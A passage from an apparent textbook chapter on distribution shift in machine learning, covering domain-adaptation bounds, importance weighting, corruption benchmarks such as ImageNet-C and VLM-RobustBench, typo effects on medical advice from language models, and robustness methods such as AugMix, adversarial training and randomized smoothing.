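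Leaving λ out can be a serious mistake. Suppose the second hospital receives exactly the same kinds of films as the first, but its radiologists label 20% of them differently. The divergence is zero, but any classifier is wrong about each disputed film at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 0.20. If f has an error of 5% at the first hospital, its error at the second is between 15% and 25%, while the measurable part of the bound is still 5%.

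The alternative is to use knowledge of the task to argue that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues made this argument for sorting Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods into positive and negative. Reviewers use different vocabulary for each kind of product, but words that praise one kind usually praise the others too. It is therefore plausible that one classifier could do well on all of them, though no amount of unlabelled text could have confirmed this.

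### When making domains look alike backfires

Many adaptation methods try to reduce the divergence, which developers can estimate, by training a network to turn inputs into internal features that have the same distribution in both domains. One way to do this is to train the network to fool a domain classifier. Matching the distributions can make results worse, as Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show with a small example in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*.

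Aligning training and target inputs so that they have the same distribution can increase the target error. In one example, training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. Predicting 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct in both domains. Adding 1 to the training inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs aligns them, since both are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the label is now 1 above 0.5 in the training domain and 1 below 0.5 in the target domain. Any classifier that uses the aligned inputs is right in one domain exactly where it is wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. If the training error is 2%, the target error is 98%. Without the alignment, a cut-off at −0.5 would have been wrong on only half of the target inputs.

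The alignment reduced the divergence to zero but raised λ from 0 to 1. A developer who monitored only training error and divergence would have seen both improve.

Alignment can do harm even without reversed labels, if label frequencies differ. Suppose half the patients at the first hospital have pneumonia, compared with 10% at the second. If alignment gives the features exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses them flags the same share of patients at both. A classifier that is perfect at the first hospital flags 50%, so it wrongly flags at least 40% of all patients at the second. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower limit on the combined error when label frequencies differ, and report that experiments on real datasets agree with it. They suggest that adaptation methods should also align the label distributions.

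### Importance weighting

If only the mix of inputs has changed, and developers know how, they can correct for the change directly. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each example by

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

which is how much more common the input is in use than in training. Under covariate shift, and provided that every input in use can also occur in training, the weighted average loss under P equals the ordinary average loss under Q.

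A classifier for road-camera images might have an error of 4% by day and 30% at night. The training and test data are 90% day and 10% night, but in use the two are equally common. The measured error is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.6%, while the true error in use is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 30% = 17%. To correct the estimate, each image is weighted by the share of its type in use divided by its share in the test data, which is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for day images and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night images. With these weights, the test set gives 0.9 × 0.56 × 4% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% ≈ 17%, which matches the true error.

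The correction has a cost in precision, because a few night images now count for half of the result. A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size, which is the actual size divided by the average of w². Here, the average is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² ≈ 2.78, so the effective sample is about 36% of the data. The same factor of 2.78 appears in the formula of Ben-David and colleagues for how reliably a weighted sample estimates the error. The cost rises quickly as night images become rarer, as the table shows for the same classifier:

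| Night images in the data | Weight of a night image | Effective sample | Unweighted error | True error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 36% | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1% | 50 | 4% | 4.3% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 17% |
| None | Undefined | None | 4.0% | 17% |

In the last row, the method fails completely because there are no night images to weight. Any weighted average of the day images still gives an error of 4%. From the data, we can conclude only that the error in use is between 2%, if the classifier makes no mistakes at night, and 52%, if it is always wrong at night.

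Developers can also apply the weights during training. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows when this helps. If no setting of the model's parameters can express the true relation between inputs and labels, the best weight with large samples is q(x)/p(x). For example, a straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere, so it should fit best where the inputs in use will be. If the model can express the true relation, equal weights are best with large samples, because every example helps to find the same correct parameters and unequal weights use the data less efficiently. For moderate samples, Shimodaira recommends choosing a weighting between the two.

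The day-night weights are easy to calculate because there are only two kinds of input. For whole images, developers have to estimate the weights from data. According to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, estimating p(x) and q(x) separately and then dividing one by the other tends to work poorly because each is hard to estimate.

Even correct weights can make a model worse if the labelling rule has changed. In an example by Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and target inputs all lie above a certain point, say 0.9. The model has a single adjustable cut-off and predicts 1 below it and 0 above it. In training, the label is 1 up to 0.7, then 0 up to 0.9, then 1 again. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which gets the training inputs above 0.9 wrong. Weighted training counts only the inputs above 0.9, so the model predicts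 1 there. Weighting therefore reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the labelling rule is unchanged, but raises it from zero to 100% if the target labels are 0. The data available for training are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to decide whether to apply the weights.

### Are the bounds tight enough to use?

The classical bounds are far too loose to certify an error rate for the models that most people use today. When developers estimate the divergence from m unlabelled examples per domain, the bound of Ben-David and colleagues includes an extra term for sampling error. In their review experiment, the classifiers had 1,600 input features, and each product had at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews. With m = 5,000 and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take roughly 420 million reviews from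 each domain. Neural networks usually have far more adjustable weights, so they would need even more examples.

Unlimited data would not make the bound tight either. In the day-night example, half the divergence is 0.4 if H contains two classifiers that disagree on exactly the night images. The bound is then at least 6.6% + 40% = 46.6%, while the true error is 17%. A related bound in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) replaces the divergence with twice the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. That term adds 80 percentage points to the bound in this example, even if the labelling rule stays the same.

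In the review experiment with clothing as the target domain, the estimated distance alone was well above one half for books and DVDs, so the bound's values were meaningless as error rates. The bound still correctly predicted that training on products more distant from clothing would give higher errors. When Ben-David and colleagues added some labelled clothing reviews, the mix of old and new data that minimized an approximation of the bound also gave low error in practice. For values close to those in the experiment, the theory implies that with more than about 3,130 labelled target examples, it is better to train on those alone, however much data the other domain has.

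Later work has broadened the theory more than tightened it. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) introduced a distance that works with other loss functions, including those for predicting a number instead of a class. Testable learning with distribution shift, a more recent approach described in Zhao's 2026 monograph, takes labelled training data and unlabelled target data, and must either return a classifier with low error or reject the target data. This replaces an untested assumption about the inputs with a check. But a method that sees no target labels still cannot detect that radiologists at another hospital grade the same films differently.

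In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024), Blanchet, Cui and colleagues instead look for the smallest shift that would raise a model's error to a given threshold. If only the mix of day and night images can change, the road-camera classifier reaches a 10% error threshold when night images rise from 10% to about 23% of the total. Their method also allows for altered inputs, and they applied it to predictions of income, health insurance and COVID-19 mortality. It measures how fragile a model is, but developers still have to judge whether a shift of that size is likely. It also treats every recorded label as correct, so it does not test what happens if the same input should receive a different label in use.

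## Perturbation shift: noise, blur, typing errors and worst-case changes

Perturbation shift is the easiest form of distribution shift to study, because researchers can produce it themselves. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after mild blurring, so researchers can alter the inputs in a labelled test set and keep the labels. The difference between a model's scores on the original and altered inputs then measures the effect of the alteration alone. As with the compressed X-rays described earlier, this works only if the alteration preserves the evidence for the label.

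### How ImageNet-C is built and scored

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the standard test of this kind for images. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, consists of altered copies of ImageNet's validation images. It contains 15 corruptions, or non-malicious perturbations, in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
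- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Most of the 15 corruptions imitate effects with a physical cause, such as Gaussian noise, which appears in low light, and motion blur, which appears when the camera moves quickly. Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Developers may train on ordinary ImageNet and other data, but the protocol discourages training on the 15 corruptions because the aim is to measure how a model handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

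Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Let E(f, c, s) be the share of images that model f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)],

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%.

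ResNet-50 also has a lower error on clean images, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, so its lower mCE doesn't by itself show that it is more robust. A second measure, relative mCE, therefore subtracts each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images before dividing. The two measures can rank networks differently. On frosted-glass blur, ResNet-50's corruption error was 89%. If AlexNet got 80% of those images wrong on average, ResNet-50 would get 0.89 × 80% = 71.2% wrong. That is fewer, but the blur would have added 47.3 points to ResNet-50's error and only 36.5 to AlexNet's, giving ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 130%. Over all the corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress in relative robustness from AlexNet to ResNet, which means the newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate in general.

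A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures how stable a network's predictions are, regardless of whether they are correct. It uses short sequences in which an image changes very slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding one pixel at a time, and counts how often the prediction changes. Networks that did well on one benchmark did not always do well on the other.

### Corruptions that are no longer new

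ImageNet's photographs include little fog or heavy compression, but training images collected from the web include more of both. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large web collection of captioned images, and easily found pictures that resemble all four groups of ImageNet-C corruptions. ImageNet-C is thus out-of-distribution relative to ImageNet but not relative to LAION. If a web-trained model scores well on ImageNet-C, it may generalize well, or its training data may simply have included many similar images.

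Models can still lose accuracy on familiar corruptions. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy drops visibly under Gaussian noise from severity 3 and under shot noise from severity 4. ImageNet-C is therefore still useful to someone who expects noisy images, even though it no longer measures how a web-trained model performs on unfamiliar inputs.

To test models on unfamiliar distortions again, Li and colleagues designed six that are too artificial to be common on the web. They applied each at five intensities to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which gave more than 130,000 images. They tested 58 vision models and, on a subset of the images, the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For comparison, 19 people completed a total of 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. In each trial, they saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then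 had 2 seconds to click on a class.

| Distortion | What it does to the image | One model's accuracy | Same model after training on the distortions | Best model against best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% | Similar |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as bent vertical segments | 51.2% | 93.6% | Similar, but people lead at the highest intensity |
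| Glitched | Shifts strips and colour channels sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% | Similar |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model far ahead |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model far ahead |
| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other images | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model far ahead |

The third and fourth columns come from a check that the task is possible. Li and colleagues took a large network trained on LAION images and trained it further on 336,000 distorted photographs. Its scores rose sharply, so the distorted images still contain enough information to identify the object, though perhaps not information that people would use.

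The LAION-C paper also reports evidence that its distortions are new. A standard measure of the distance between two sets of image features gave about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Models also scored much lower on LAION-C, but that is weaker evidence, because a test can be hard even when its distortions are familiar.

The best models matched or beat the best human observers, although people had been far ahead only a few years earlier. This is good evidence that progress since ImageNet-C has not come only from seeing the test corruptions in training, but it applies to the best of 58 models. The network in the table had 99.8% accuracy on the undistorted images but failed on three quarters of those with stickers. The people were also working under time pressure. Models and people tended to fail on different images. On a scale where 0 means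 no more agreement than chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same images, they scored between 0 and 0.4. Li and colleagues think the models use many cues at once, very probably including the background, so their success on a sticker-covered dog may not carry over to a setting where the background is misleading.

### Vision-language models and the limits of an average

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They altered the images in 49 ways. They applied 42 of these at low, medium and high severity, while the other 7, such as flipping the image, had no severity levels, giving 133 settings in total. The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, most of which require looking at the image, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level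 problems. The main results cover the nine models that answer directly. A separate analysis covers the two that reason at length before answering.

How bad an image looked was a poor predictor of how much the models' scores fell. On MMBench, strong darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while frosted-glass blur at its mildest setting lowered them by 8.1. This blur sometimes did more harm at low severity than at high. The largest losses came from resampling the image to another size and from geometric changes such as elastic stretching. Each model lost between 26 and 34 points at its worst setting.

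Saxena and colleagues suggest a reason but did not test it. Most of these models use a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. Darkening preserves the arrangement of pixels within a patch, whereas resampling and glass blur change it.

Some of the losses may arise because the answer key no longer fits the changed images. Turning the image upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9, but the questions and the answer key stayed the same. For questions about which object is on the left or what colour the car is, the old answer is wrong for the new image, so a model that answers correctly loses the point. Glass blur and resampling do not change the correct answers in this way.

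A drop in accuracy also means different things on different tests, because models can answer some questions without looking. Saxena and colleagues measure reliance on the image by removing it altogether. Visual gain is the accuracy with the clean image minus the accuracy with no image, and relative corruption error is the drop caused by a corruption divided by the visual gain. Their figures for one model, Molmo2-8B, show why the division matters:

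| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the clean image | 88.4% | 31.2% |
| Accuracy without an image | 40.0% | 23.8% |
| Visual gain | 48.4 points | 7.4 points |
| Largest drop in any setting | 33.9 points | 5.6 points |
| Share of the visual gain lost | 70% | 76% |

Judged by points alone, the model looks six times as robust on MMMU-Pro. In fact, the worst corruption removes about the same share of what the image contributes, and there was simply less to lose. (With so small a gain, noise matters too. Another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, did slightly better on MMMU-Pro with corrupted images than with clean ones, but the average difference comes to about three questions out of 532.)

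An average over settings would have hidden the failures. On MMBench, Molmo2-8B lost only about 2 points on average across the 133 settings, and no more than 1 point under nine tenths of the mild corruptions. It lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy in just six settings. The average is a poor guide for an application that meets one of those six settings on every image, as would happen if the software around the model enlarged images in a harmful way before passing them on.

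A second benchmark shows that averaging over questions hides changes as well. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, began with 4,000 multiple-choice questions and kept 849, favouring varied ones on which three small models changed their answers as the image got worse. They then tested 13 models on 19 corruptions at five severities. Comparing each corrupted image with its clean original gives four outcomes:

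| | Right on the corrupted image | Wrong on the corrupted image |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean image | 39.9% | 12.0% |
| Wrong on the clean image | 4.8% | 43.2% |

Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, but nearly 17% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Sui and colleagues argue that the new correct answers are mostly a sign of instability, because stronger corruption produced more of them while also making more correct answers wrong. Even when an answer stayed right, the model gave it less probability, although the average drop was only about 2 percentage points.

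Sui and colleagues warn against reading their figures as the normal rate of failure, because they chose questions that react to corruption. Their results can therefore be compared with those of VLM-RobustBench only in their overall pattern. On both benchmarks, models did worst when fine detail and outlines changed, and on the second, blur did the most harm to answers that had been correct. Sui and colleagues found that damage to correct answers generally grew with severity, while in VLM-RobustBench some mild corruptions were worse than strong ones. These findings do not necessarily conflict, since the first concerns averages over families of corruptions, the second concerns individual corruptions, and each team set its own severity scale.

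Software filters only roughly reproduce the conditions cameras face in the real world. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains about 7,200 examples of physical difficulties a robot might encounter, such as glare, transparent cups, odd viewing angles and cluttered tables. For a subset, the researchers edited ordinary scenes to add the difficulty and asked the same question before and after. Accuracy for the Qwen3.6 models fell from 64.3% to 40.1%. For InternVL3.5, it fell from 10.0% to 9.9%, but those models were already failing on the original scenes, so the small drop doesn't show whether they are robust.

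Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial models. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% on the full benchmark and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.8%, while the best open model scored 58.1%. There are no matching scores on clean inputs, so the effect of the difficult conditions can't be separated from the difficulty of the tasks, some of which require the model to mark an object's position very precisely. Answers were limited to 64 tokens (words or fragments of words), which leaves little room for step-by-step reasoning, so the results may understate what models designed to reason can do.

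*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tests how corruption affects reasoning about diagrams by blurring, rotating, fading and cropping the images in chemistry and mathematics questions. The paper reports that high accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict robustness. It sorts the new errors by whether the model misread text, misjudged a spatial relation, made a mistake in symbolic reasoning or misunderstood the meaning. This breakdown is useful to developers because better reasoning is unlikely to help a model that has misread a chemical symbol.

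### Typing errors, layout and tone in text

Misspellings and extra spaces usually don't change what a text means to a human reader, but they can change the tokens a language model receives. A misspelling can split a common word into several rarer tokens, and extra spaces can add tokens. Fonts matter only when the model receives the text as an image.

In *The Medium is the Message*, a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether altering patients' messages in nine ways affects AI medical advice. The study covered more than 6,700 clinical scenarios, according to Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*. The changes included typing errors, extra white space, uncertain or dramatic language, and swapped or missing gender markers. Each represented a group of real patients, such as people with limited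 English or little experience with computers for typing errors and stray spaces. The researchers used a language model to make the changes and instructed it to preserve all clinical facts, such as medication and earlier diagnoses.

They then gave the original and altered messages to four language models, including GPT-4 and a smaller medical model. The models had to decide whether each patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit, or receive a resource such as a laboratory test. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that advice to stay at home became 7 to 9 percent more common under all nine kinds of change. Colourful language, such as slang and dramatic expressions, had the largest effect. The models also made about 7 percent more errors for female patients, and this bias persisted after the researchers removed every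 gender cue.

The direction of these errors matters more than their number. Suppose typing errors cause a model to switch its advice from "see a doctor" to "stay at home" for 40 patients, half of whom need a doctor. Twenty answers become wrong and twenty become right, so accuracy is unchanged, but twenty more ill people are told to stay at home. As MIT News notes, overall accuracy would probably miss many of the worst results.

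Some of the nine changes may have been good reasons to give different advice. A typing error has no medical meaning, but a doctor may judge a case differently if the patient sounds unsure about a symptom, and a patient's sex affects how likely some diseases are. In follow-up work, however, the MIT group found that the same changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians, which suggests that they should not have affected the models either.

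Later test sets try to rule out the problem in advance. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains 800 clinical contexts for comparing clinicians with models. It excludes cases that involve pregnancy, ovarian or prostate cancer and similar conditions before swapping or deleting gender markers. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) applies a similar filter, based on six lists of terms, to questions about how urgently patients need care. In one of its sources, it changes the tone of the patient's message but leaves the accompanying health record unchanged. Both still use a language model to rewrite the text, and an instruction such as "add colorful language" could easily make a symptom sound worse than it was.

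The MIT figures come from GPT-4 and three other models of its period. They cannot be applied to the reasoning models of 2026, which work through a problem before they answer. Such a model might disregard a typing error, but it might also treat a hesitant tone as evidence and base its reasoning on it. A hospital would have to run the paired test on the model it intends to use.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

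Nobody chose the typing errors or the blur in these experiments because they would fool a particular model. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone has chosen to cause the largest possible error in a given model on a given input. The two cases call for different measures. For a set C of corruptions, average-case robustness is

average over c in C of P[f(c(x)) = y],

the accuracy on a typical corrupted input. Worst-case robustness is

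P[f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ b],

the share of inputs that the model gets right whatever change δ an opponent adds within a budget b. The budget might limit how far any pixel may move, for example. For text, it could limit the number of altered characters.

A model can be nearly perfect on random changes and still useless against worst-case ones. Suppose there are 1,000 permitted changes to each image, and exactly one of them makes the classifier fail. Accuracy is 99.9% if the change is picked at random, but zero if an opponent can find the one that causes the failure.

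Images make such failures likely because they contain so many values. A simple classifier might multiply each value in a 224 by 224 colour image by a weight of +a or −a, add up the results, and decide by whether the sum is positive. The image has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If random noise moves each value up or down by ε, most of the effects cancel out, and the sum typically changes by about εa√d. An opponent who knows the weights can move every value in the direction that pushes the sum towards the wrong answer. The sum then changes by εad, which is √d, or about 388, times as much, although each value still moves by only ε. Neural networks are not this simple, but the example explains how a model can tolerate visible noise and still fail on a change that people cannot see.

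Which measure matters depends on whether anyone has a reason to attack the model. Research on speech recognition has concentrated on street noise and background chatter, which are always present. With a filter for prohibited images, people will keep trying to get past it. mCE gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, so even without opponents it is not the error to expect in a particular place. A camera inside a warehouse, for example, will never record snow. The worst of the 133 settings in VLM-RobustBench applies the same operation to every image, and nobody tailored it to the model, so it is not an adversarial worst case either.

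Robustness to adversarial perturbations and robustness to ordinary ones are related but not interchangeable. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence that attackers had already bypassed still made predictions considerably steadier under ordinary perturbations. But a guarantee for tiny changes to each pixel does not cover fog, which changes many pixels by a large amount.

Worst-case robustness is also much harder to measure. Researchers can estimate average accuracy by sampling changes, but finding the worst case requires a search through all permitted changes, and there are far too many to try. If an attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed, so accuracy under any known attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Many published defences held up in their first tests but quickly failed against new attacks.

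## Training models to withstand perturbations

Training a model on altered inputs is the most direct way to prepare it for them. Data augmentation adds randomly changed copies of the training examples, such as slightly rotated photographs, with their original labels. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still lists it as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. Augmentation prepares a model for typical changes, but an opponent may look for the worst one. Developers can defend against such an opponent with adversarial training, which trains on the most harmful changes it can find, or with randomized smoothing, which can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer.

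### AugMix

Developers could blur some of the training images to prepare a network for blur. But networks tend to memorize the particular corruption they see in training and then fail on others, as Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues point out in *AugMix* (2019). Their method produces more varied images. For each training photograph, it takes these steps:

1. Build three chains of alterations. Each chain applies one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating or shifting the image.
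2. Mix the three resulting images into one, pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to 1.
3. Mix the result with the original photograph in a random proportion, which is half and half on average.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second altered version.
5. Train the network to classify the original correctly and to give similar answers for all three versions.

The mixing keeps the altered images recognizable, whereas one long chain of operations can quickly ruin an image. The last step uses the loss

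ℓ(p₀, y) + λ · ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)].

Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the class probabilities that the network predicts for the original and the two altered versions, and M is their average. KL(p‖M) = Σ p ln(p/M) measures how far a prediction is from that average, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a network with two classes gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.9 for the first altered version and 0.3 for the second. The average is 0.7 and the penalty is λ × 0.19. If all three probabilities were 0.9, the penalty would be zero. It would also be zero if the network gave all three versions the same wrong prediction, so the first term, which uses the label, is still necessary.

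On ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on clean images fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. The 80.6% baseline is worse than the 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured for the same architecture, so only the comparison within the paper is fair. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in 10 classes, random chains alone gave most of the benefit, reducing the error from 26.9% with ordinary training to 17.0%. Mixing the chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty for disagreement reduced it to 11.2%.

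Augmentation can also teach a network something false. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of changing a bird's colours so that it looks like another species but keeping its original label.

### Why resemblance to the test matters

To keep the test fair, AugMix leaves out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, including noise, blur, and changes of contrast and brightness. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this may not be enough. They trained networks on several kinds of alteration other than motion blur, then tested them on motion-blurred images. Geometric changes helped a great deal, while colour changes did not help. The training procedure overlaid altered copies of each image, as AugMix does, and overlaid shifted copies look much like motion blur.

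To measure such resemblance, the researchers used the features in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. They represented each alteration by the average change it causes in those features. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

min over a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖,

where f(a) and f(c) are the average feature changes for an augmentation a and a corruption c, and the minimum runs over 100,000 random augmentations. They chose the minimum because a few similar examples in training can be enough. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noise in the mixture was almost zero.

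They then compared 512 augmentation schemes, one for each combination of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a scheme's distance from the corruption and its error was above 0.6, so schemes more similar to the corruption usually gave lower errors. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between images.

Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, setting their severities so that an ordinary network found the two sets equally hard. The table gives the average error on both sets, without the AlexNet adjustment. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, AutoAugment uses a combination of operations that an automatic search selected for accuracy on clean images, and DeepAugment alters images using a network's internal features.

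| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

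Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps 60% of its gain on the new corruptions, while Patch Gaussian keeps only about an eighth. The network with default augmentation does equally well on both sets, so the new corruptions are not harder in general. Five models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation show no consistent loss on them. The broader augmentation methods keep more of their gain, probably because they are more likely to include something similar to a new corruption.

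Even this result depends on which corruptions are tested. Without two of the ten new corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the baseline's 57.4%, while AugMix is still about three points better. Wiles and colleagues likewise expect augmentation to work to the extent that it imitates how real images vary.

### Adversarial training

Random alterations rarely include the one that does the most harm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore train against an opponent who searches for it:

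min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights and S is the set of changes the opponent may make, for example all changes that move each colour value by at most ε. The loss ℓ is smooth and also depends on the network's confidence, so the search can follow its gradient.

The inner loop looks for the change δ that causes the largest loss with the current weights. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the step

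x′ ← Π[x′ + α · sign(∇ℓ)].

The gradient ∇ℓ shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. PGD moves every value by α in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection Π then cuts any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. The outer loop updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. The search then starts again on the next images, because a change that caused an error with the old weights may not cause one with the new weights.

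Searching for altered images with ten PGD steps makes training take about eleven times as much computation, because each update needs ten gradient calculations for the search and one more to change the weights. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean images. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it raised the average clean error of four networks from 5.4% to 17.3%. Mądry and colleagues found that the networks also have to be considerably larger, because the boundary between classes becomes more complicated when it has to stay away from every training image.

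If the inner maximum were small for every image, no permitted change could fool the network. But PGD only finds a lower bound on that maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended at many different points, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjecture that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to do much better, but the result doesn't rule out a rare, much worse change that gradients fail to reveal.

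Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and more than 64% when the attacker could not inspect the network.

Many published defences have failed against new attacks, so RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests submitted models with the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack, and restricts the kinds of defence it accepts. In October 2020 its leading CIFAR-10 entry, a large network called WideResNet-70-16, had 91.10% accuracy on clean images and 65.87% under attack. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, and any wrong answer counted as a success. Within that limit, the attacks made the network misclassify more than a quarter of the images it normally classified correctly. The result is six years old, so it does not show what the method can achieve now.

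### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides a proof of robustness that does not depend on any particular attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed its best-known form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of each copy, classifies each one with an ordinary classifier, and returns the most frequently predicted class. Developers usually train the classifier on noisy images too, because it would otherwise do badly on the copies.

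Let pA be the probability that the classifier returns the leading class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The vote then stays the same for every change to the input whose length is less than

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the colour values. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 is the point with 90% of the probability below it. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

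R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

To see why, suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps the old cloud, which limits how much the votes can change. The leading class loses the most votes if a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement separates it from the runner-up. In that worst case, its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), while the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). At r = 0.3, the leading class still has at least 75% of the votes and the runner-up has at most 25%. The two classes cannot tie until r ≈ 0.64. This argument doesn't depend on the classifier's internal structure, so it works for a network of any size.

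In practice, developers can only estimate pA. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, they can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies that all receive the same answer, the radius is 1.91, so a hundred times as much computation per image increases the radius by just over half.

The certificate does not guarantee that the answer is correct. If the classifier mistakes a dog for a cat on 90% of the noisy copies, the formula certifies "cat" with the same radius as it would if the image showed a cat. Raising the noise level σ makes it possible to certify larger changes, but it also hides more of the image and can reduce accuracy.

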